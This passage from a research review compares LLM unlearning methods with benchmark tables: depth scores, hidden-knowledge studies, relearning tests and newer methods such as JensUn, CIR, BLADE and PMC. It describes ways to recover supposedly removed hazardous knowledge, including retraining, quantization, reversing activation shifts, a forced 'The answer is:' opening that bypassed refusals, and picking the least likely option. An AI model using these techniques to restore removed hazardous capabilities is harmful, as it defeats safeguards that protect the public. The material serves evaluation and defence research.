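The sums cover only layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ exceeds 0.05, since smaller drops are mostly noise. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the activations reveal no more about it than the retain-only model's do.

For example, one answer tested after DPO with refusals contained the words "historical fiction". At layer 13, activations from the retain-only model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30, but those from the unlearned model lowered it by only 0.30. By this measure, unlearning had removed 23% of the knowledge at that layer. The score over all layers was 0.21. A simpler technique, which applies the model's output matrix directly to the middle layers, gave the same answer a score of 0.80. Unlearning had apparently shifted the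 activations so much that this matrix could not decode them, although the original model's later layers could still use them.

Control experiments support the measure. Models that had seen half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50. The score also separated 30 models that knew the facts from 30 that didn't with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for extraction strength. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

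The next table gives the scores for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model after unlearning twenty TOFU authors. Lee, Kim and Jo chose each method's settings using a combination of forgetting, privacy and utility that excluded UDS.

| Method | Unlearning depth score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 0.52 |
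| IDK fine-tuning | 0.25 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO score above 0.77. The families overlap, with preference-based methods ranging from 0.62 to 0.82 and RMU within that range. Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. When the researchers included UDS in the criteria for selecting settings, the preferred learning rate for NPO rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and its score rose from 0.62 to 0.82, matching AltPO's original score.

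These results partly confirm the suspicion that some methods keep utility by changing little. IDK fine-tuning preserved utility well in the OpenUnlearning comparison, on a model of the same size, but it has by far the lowest depth score here. In one such model, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and biographical details. But AltPO preserved utility about as well and is among the deepest methods here, so good utility is not in itself a sign of shallow unlearning. (The two studies used separate training runs.)

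UDS can't exceed 1, so it doesn't distinguish clean removal from activations badly damaged by unlearning. It should therefore be reported with a measure of utility. The evidence also covers only short factual answers from TOFU. UDS requires a retain-only model, but ranking 150 unlearned models by $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$ alone, which doesn't need one, gave almost the same order.

### Two ways to hide an answer

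In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap looked for hidden knowledge in 23 publicly available models that had unlearned cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), many scored close to chance on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions when they had to choose a letter. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four options. In 14 of the models, the correct text still ranked first for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

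They found two mechanisms. In the models with the best standard scores, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, while their activity on other text stayed weak. This disrupted the computation of the answer but left the underlying knowledge in place, which agrees with Dang, Hoang and colleagues' comparison of unlearning to a backdoor. After gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output, and the damage extended to unrelated text.

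The second mechanism fits the collapsed logits and widespread side effects that other studies found with NPO. It also appears in more than one of the usual families of methods, since TAR builds on RMU but behaved like gradient ascent here.

凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that in several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. It also reports that in models unlearned with CUT, the first version of RMU, or another method, K-FADE, the correct text ranked first for 32% to 47% of questions. Reversing a single shared shift in the activations raised this to between 72% and 84%. For these methods, most of the effect therefore seems to be interference that leaves the knowledge in place. Infobae points out that the study did not test whether any of the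 models could help someone carry out an attack.

### Do recovery tests teach the knowledge back?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of these tests give the model new information. If researchers retrain a model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned from the papers. They also found that results vary considerably between tasks and that many tests rely on misleading correlations. They recommend giving the model as little new information as possible during a test and choosing tasks that match the intended use.

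The criticism weakens some of the results much more than others:

| Result | Could the test supply the knowledge? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the WMDP forget set | Yes | Differences between methods, though general damage may explain them |
| Retraining on unrelated tasks | Hardly | Good evidence of hidden knowledge |
| Quantization | No | Good evidence if the score rises above a retain-only model's |
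| Adversarial prompts on TOFU | Only if a prompt contains hints | Some verbatim recoveries; the overall rates need a baseline |
| Repeated sampling | No, but guesses can succeed | Good evidence for facts that are hard to guess |
| Activation patching | The original model knows the answer, but the retain-only baseline corrects for this | Good evidence on TOFU |
| Probabilities of the answer texts | Hardly, though wording may give some answers away | Good evidence for the 14 models as a group |

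The criticism also applies to Diamant and colleagues' finding that examples in the prompt restored most of ELM's score on harmless biology questions, since some of those examples may have contained useful information. It matters less for Tian and Zhou's relearning test, because its ten forget-set examples can't cover much of the subject.

Retraining an unlearned model can still help show how much knowledge was removed if a retain-only model gets the same training for comparison, as in Dorna and colleagues' tests of their metrics. WMDP has no retain-only model, so Fan and colleagues' relearning results can't show how much each method removed.

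In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by retraining unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Any improvement on the second group must largely come from knowledge the model already had. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, as 凤凰网 reports. The methods included GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers, according to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the experiments. Feng and colleagues' main objection therefore doesn't explain away the finding that both a gradient-ascent method and a representation-level method can leave much of the knowledge in place.

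Deeb and Roger warn in their abstract that unlearning may look more robust when a model learned the facts through extra fine-tuning, as in benchmarks like TOFU, than when it learned them in pretraining. AltPO's high depth score comes from fine-tuned facts, so it may not carry over to knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of pretraining documents.

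## Can damage be reduced without weakening the forgetting?

Collateral damage has several sources. The forget loss in gradient ascent (GA) has no minimum, GA's updates affect any fact with similar activations, and a fixed retain weight may suit one stage of training better than another. Newer methods change the loss, the updates, the retain weight, or some combination of these. Most are reported to both reduce damage and strengthen forgetting, but largely in tests by their own developers.

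### A bounded forget loss

JensUn, the method that *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces, trains a model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. DPO with refusals and IDK fine-tuning aim at something similar, but JensUn uses a different loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$,

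$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q, M)$$

$M$ gives every token at least half the probability that $P$ or $Q$ gives it, so neither KL term can exceed $\log 2$. The JSD therefore always lies between 0 and about 0.69.

GA's forget loss can fall without limit, so the reduction can outweigh any damage elsewhere. Under JensUn, each token of the refusal can lower the forget loss by at most 0.69 over the whole run. Once the model gives that token a probability near one, further changes barely reduce the loss.

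Cross-entropy on a refusal also stops at zero, but it has no upper bound, and it pushes hardest at the start, when the refusal is very unlikely. The paper compares the two losses by adding up the absolute sizes of their pushes on all the logits. For a refusal token with probability $q$, the total is $2(1-q)$ for cross-entropy and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the JSD:

| Probability of the refusal token | Total push, cross-entropy | Total push, JSD |
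|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

JensUn's retain loss is the JSD between the new model's predictions and the original's. Its gradient is zero before training, when the two models are identical, so it doesn't counteract a cross-entropy forget loss in the first steps, when that loss is strongest. In the paper's runs, the quality of the model's answers dropped early under cross-entropy and never recovered. With the JSD as the forget loss, the two gradients stayed similar in size and quality held steady. The JSD's upper bound doesn't guarantee this, because the retain loss has the same bound as the forget loss.

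The main test uses 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, which Llama-3.2-3B learned about in pretraining. A fact counts as remembered if the model answers any of 15 paraphrases correctly, with or without other questions and answers in the prompt. For the win rate, a language model compares the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's, and 0.50 means it judges the two equally good.

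| Method | Facts still remembered | Related facts kept | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 60.1% | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| GA | 0% | 0% | 23.4 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 2% | 46.8% | 57.5 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 57.6 | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 49.6 | 0.37 |
| KL instead of JSD | 1% | 51.3% | 58.1 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 57.7 | 0.48 |

JensUn caused more forgetting than NPO and less damage. RMU preserved slightly more of the related facts but lowered the MMLU score by ten points. With the KL version, the model already forgot almost everything, so the JSD seems to improve utility rather than forgetting. Refusals also rarely spread to related questions, appearing in about 4% of answers, though this rose to 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

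The gain is smaller on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people. When Phi-3 Mini was trained to forget ten of these people, correct answers under a similar worst-case test fell from 79% to 6% with JensUn, compared with 22% for GradDiff and 50% for NPO. But JensUn also reduced correct answers about related subjects from 61% to 42%. SimNPO preserved slightly more of these (46%) but removed much less of the targeted knowledge. This test did not include RMU.

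### Forgetting fewer tokens

Zhang, Qian and colleagues blamed collapse on the penalty for common words but did not test what happens without it. Selective unlearning comes close to such a test. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train two assistant models, one on all the data and one on the retain set only. A token enters the forget loss if the assistants disagree about it by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

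$$\lvert p_{\text{all}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - p_{\text{retain}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\rvert > \gamma$$

In a sentence about Carmen Montenegro, both assistants would predict "of" after "in the genre", but only the one trained on her biography would predict "Historical". The method also selects two tokens on either side of each chosen token, to remove the whole phrase. It then applies gradient ascent to all the selected tokens and ordinary training to the retain set.

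GradDiff is the fairest comparison because it applies the same two losses to every token. The MUSE columns below show scores for answers to questions, and the TOFU columns show truth ratios rescaled so that higher is better.

| Method | MUSE News: forget set | MUSE News: retain set | TOFU: other invented authors | TOFU: world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
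| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Selective, simple word-count assistants | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Selective, language-model assistants | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

On MUSE News, selecting tokens raised retained knowledge from 0.17 to at most 0.20, compared with 0.55 for the original model. Penalizing common words therefore seems to explain little of the damage here, although the five-token window still covers some of them. NPO kept more knowledge, and its forget-set score of 0.37 is also much closer to the retain-only model's, which was 0.33 in the SimNPO paper. On TOFU, selection improved results on other invented authors, but GradDiff scored higher on world facts. GradDiff's score there was also higher than the model's before unlearning, so that measure can't reflect preserved knowledge alone. Wan and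 colleagues did not compare their method with RMU.

### Removing shared directions from the update

Unlearning the capital of France also affects the capital of Spain, mainly because the two facts have similar activations. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), the method of Sondej and Yang, removes what most texts have in common before it calculates the update. During each pass through the forget set, CIR stores each token's activation $a$ and gradient $g$ for every MLP it trains. It then calculates their mean and their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most. With $m$ the mean rescaled to length one and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ the leading components, the next pass uses

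$$a' = a - (a\cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{clean}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

CIR cleans $g$ in the same way and builds the update from what remains of both vectors. Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They assume that a direction common to many texts has little to do with any particular fact. They point out that this assumption would fail for a general tendency such as deceptiveness, which may itself show up in many texts.

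CIR works with different forget losses. Sondej and Yang prefer one that resembles representation rerouting but acts on the output each MLP adds to the activations. It uses the dot product with the original output instead of the cosine, because a model can lower the cosine just by adding a large random vector, which does unnecessary damage.

An ablation separates the effects of the two ideas. The researchers stopped each run once the loss on general text had risen by 0.5%, then retrained the model on other hazardous facts. Accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions returned to 57% after rerouting alone, 44% with CIR added, and 37% with CIR and the new loss. Most of the improvement therefore came from cleaning the update with CIR.

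In the main experiments, CIR had to stop at a 0.1% rise, while GradDiff and rerouting could go up to 3%. After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still about 80 times that of the better of the other two on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because those two methods produced almost no lasting reduction. Sondej and Yang tested neither NPO nor RMU.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, a second team (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since filled part of that gap by adding CIR to RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. With cybersecurity as the target, RMU alone lowered the MMLU score from 65.1 to 52.8, while RMU with CIR lowered it only to 64.1. Accuracy on the forgotten questions was about 28% in both cases. On biology, CIR raised the MMLU score after unlearning from 45.5 to 63.7, again with nearly equal forgetting. This is the clearest evidence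 that a repair can reduce damage without weakening the forgetting. But RMU usually lowers MMLU by only a few points, so much of the damage that CIR prevented may have come from the settings or the data. CIR hardly improved MMLU when the task was to forget the dates of historical events.

### Utility as a constraint

Instead of fixing the retain weight $\lambda$ in advance, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, set a budget $\varepsilon$ for the retain loss and adjust the weight during training:

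$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_r(\theta) \leq \varepsilon$$

BLADE trains only added weights (LoRA). Each round goes as follows:

1. Take three quick steps of ordinary training on the retain set, to repair earlier damage.
2. On a new batch of retain text, measure how far the loss is over budget, $r = L_r - \varepsilon$.
3. Take one slower step to lower $L_f + \lambda r + \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0, r)^2$.
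4. If $r$ is positive, raise $\lambda$ by $\rho\, r$. Otherwise lower it by a tenth of $\rho\,\lvert r\rvert$.

With $\rho = 0.1$, going over budget by 2 raises $\lambda$ by 0.2, while staying under it by the same amount lowers $\lambda$ by only 0.02, so protection increases faster than it relaxes. The term $\lambda r$ still affects training when the loss is within budget, so in practice BLADE minimizes a weighted sum whose weight is adjusted automatically during training.

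The forget loss makes the model uncertain. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log V$ when all $V$ tokens are equally likely. BLADE's loss for each token is

$$\max(0,\; 0.7\log V - H(p))$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss on a token reaches zero when the model is as uncertain as it would be in an even choice among about 3,800 tokens. After that, the token no longer affects the update.

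The table gives results for twenty TOFU authors on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and for MUSE Books on Llama-2-7B.

| Method | TOFU: model utility | TOFU: probability of forgotten answers | TOFU: overlap with forgotten answers | Books: questions on the novels | Books: questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
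| NPO | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| RMU | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| BLADE | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

BLADE keeps more utility than NPO and RMU on both benchmarks, but it over-forgets, because its forget-set scores are lower than theirs and far below the retain-only model's. On TOFU, RMU comes closest to forgetting the right amount. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine the measures into a score that rises with any further drop on the forget set, so BLADE gets 0.80 and the retain-only model 0.68. BLADE sometimes answers forget-set questions with strings of meaningless tokens, which the researchers defend as less misleading than a plausible false answer. Its PrivLeak scores on TOFU lie between 50 and 88, far from the ideal of zero, although the researchers interpret any positive value as a sign that nothing leaks.

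The comparison probably exaggerates BLADE's lead. Most of the other methods ran with default settings, and SimNPO barely forgot anything, although it ranked first when Dorna and colleagues tuned it on the same task. The other methods also apparently trained all the weights, while BLADE used LoRA. When BLADE trained all the weights on MUSE Books, its score on the questions to keep fell from 0.66 to 0.31, so LoRA may account for much of the gap. Removing the constraint instead lowered the score to 0.09, and removing the repair steps lowered it only to 0.63. Each of these ablations was run once.

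On MUSE News, BLADE preserved more utility than NPO and RMU (0.49 compared with 0.43 for each) but forgot less. PDU, another method that constrains utility, did slightly better than BLADE on both measures. But PDU collapsed when the forget set became four times as large, and also at the second of several successive requests. BLADE's combined score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 throughout these tests, an advantage for a company that receives requests continually.

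### Training on the model's own answers

Partial model collapse (PMC) trains the model on its own answers instead of training it against the forget-set answers. For each forget-set question, Scholten and colleagues sample several answers from the current model, select the one that shares the fewest words with the original model's answer, and train the model to give it. They repeat this with new samples, along with ordinary training on the retain set. The name comes from *model collapse*, the loss of variety in a model that trains repeatedly on its own output.

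Suppose 5% of a model's answers leave out the fact. The chance that at least one of ten samples leaves it out is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If training reproduced the selected answers perfectly, 40% of answers in the next round would leave out the fact, and over 99% in the round after that. Scholten and colleagues prove that the process converges on the best-scoring answers, provided the model can fit the selected answers exactly and initially gives the best-scoring ones a nonzero probability.

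The developer needs only the questions, which helps when privacy rules forbid keeping the data to be erased. But selection uses the original model's answer as the reference, so the sensitive text can still appear in the process.

The researchers tested PMC on twenty TOFU authors with three models of up to 12 billion parameters. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method, which is fairer than the procedure in most of these papers. PMC forgot more at a given level of utility than GA, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and the refusal methods. The researchers did not test RMU on any model, or NPO on the largest one. Their forgetting score rewards low word overlap, so an empty answer gets a perfect score, and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model typically learned to end its reply immediately.

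Their attacks are better evidence. PMC leaked less than the other methods when the researchers sampled 100 answers per question, and when they forced each answer to begin with "The answer is:", an opening that got past the refusals of IDK fine-tuning. They also rewrote 84 forget-set questions as multiple choice. After NPO, the model often gave the correct answer the lowest probability, so an attacker could find it by choosing the least likely option. PMC's models did not show this pattern.

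### Relearning and minor components

*Unlearning That Lasts* retrained its unlearned models on unrelated facts, and separately on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten answers. When JensUn had run for its default 200 unlearning steps, retraining raised the share of remembered facts from zero to 3% with unrelated facts and 23% with the retain set. With 400 unlearning steps, the share ended at 3% in both cases. RMU ended at about 14% with unrelated facts and 23% with the retain set, and GradDiff ended at around 50%. JensUn therefore needed the longer unlearning to outperform RMU after retraining on the retain set. When the researchers retrained a JensUn model on two of the five topics, it recovered 9 of 60 facts about the other three.

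In the one relearning test its developers ran, BLADE's combined score on TOFU fell by 69% on average after one pass of retraining on the forget set. This retraining supplies the answers, so the fall is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning. Scholten and colleagues leave relearning to future work, and Wan and colleagues report no such test.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. They sorted the principal components of a model's activations by variance and found that unlearning mostly moves activations along the few with the highest variance. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the minor components, which have low variance. Under a linear approximation, the share of the change that $T$ steps of retraining undo along a component with variance $\sigma^2$ is

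$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

for some constant $c$. If retraining has undone 95% of the change along one component, it has undone only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The reason is that the attacker's texts share the high-variance directions with the forgotten ones, so almost any text on the subject helps to restore them.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the mean and the leading components from the activations before calculating the forget loss. CIR applies a similar step to the update, and the two methods can be combined. In the table, "Sondej–Yang loss" is the forget loss that Sondej and Yang developed for CIR. Retraining used 80% of the forget-set facts, and the accuracy figures are for the other 20%.

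| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity: after unlearning | Cybersecurity: after retraining | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| Sondej–Yang loss with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
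| Sondej–Yang loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MCU alone barely helped RMU. With CIR, it lowered accuracy after retraining by 3 to 8 points and left MMLU almost unchanged, though RMU's forgetting was slightly weaker to begin with. Removing random directions instead gave 37.6% on cybersecurity, no better than CIR without MCU, so the choice of directions matters. But the tests are small. If Xiao and colleagues used Sondej and Yang's 144-question biology set, a fifth of it is about 29 questions, and a gap of three points is roughly one question. Their results also vary with the number of components removed. On biology, removing only two left accuracy after retraining at 36.7%, worse than without MCU.

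### What the repairs cost

| Method | Data needed besides the forget set | Computation | Tuning | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | Retain set, with the original model's predictions | 15 minutes on two graphics processors for 100 facts | Learning rate and retain weight | Its developers' own history questions; RWKU |
| Selective unlearning | Retain set, also used to train an assistant | Small for word-count assistants, large for language models | Threshold for each benchmark | TOFU, MUSE News |
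| CIR | Optional retain set, but results are worse without it | 1 to 2 seconds per fact on one processor | Similar results with 12 to 48 components | WMDP; by Xiao and colleagues also on dates |
| BLADE | Retain set | 1.1 to 2.2 times as long as NPO, with under half the memory | Budget and learning rate for each type of benchmark | TOFU, MUSE, KnowUndo (copyright and privacy) |
| PMC | Retain set; needs only the questions from the forget set | 20 minutes to over three hours, partly for sampling | Retain weight and number of samples | TOFU, MUSE News |
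| MCU | Retain set | One extra decomposition of the activations | Number of components | WMDP, dates |

Some of these drawbacks are larger than they look. Selective unlearning with language-model assistants requires a model trained on the retain set alone, which at the scale of pretraining is what unlearning is supposed to avoid. BLADE limits the retain loss to a multiple of its value near the start of training. The multiple is 0.85 on TOFU and 3.2 on MUSE and KnowUndo, so on the latter two the loss may roughly triple before it counts as a violation. LoRA also leaves the original weights intact. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as a convenience, since a developer can switch the added weights off, but it also means that a company asked to erase someone's data still has the full model.

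Of these methods, only CIR has results from a second team, and that team was developing an addition to it. JensUn's lead over GradDiff and NPO in keeping related facts is large only on questions its own developers wrote, and PMC's main comparison uses only TOFU. Nobody has run JensUn, CIR, BLADE and PMC on the same task, and their parts may not combine well. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put NPO's forget loss into BLADE, the model kept its general knowledge but still recited the Harry Potter passages almost word for word.
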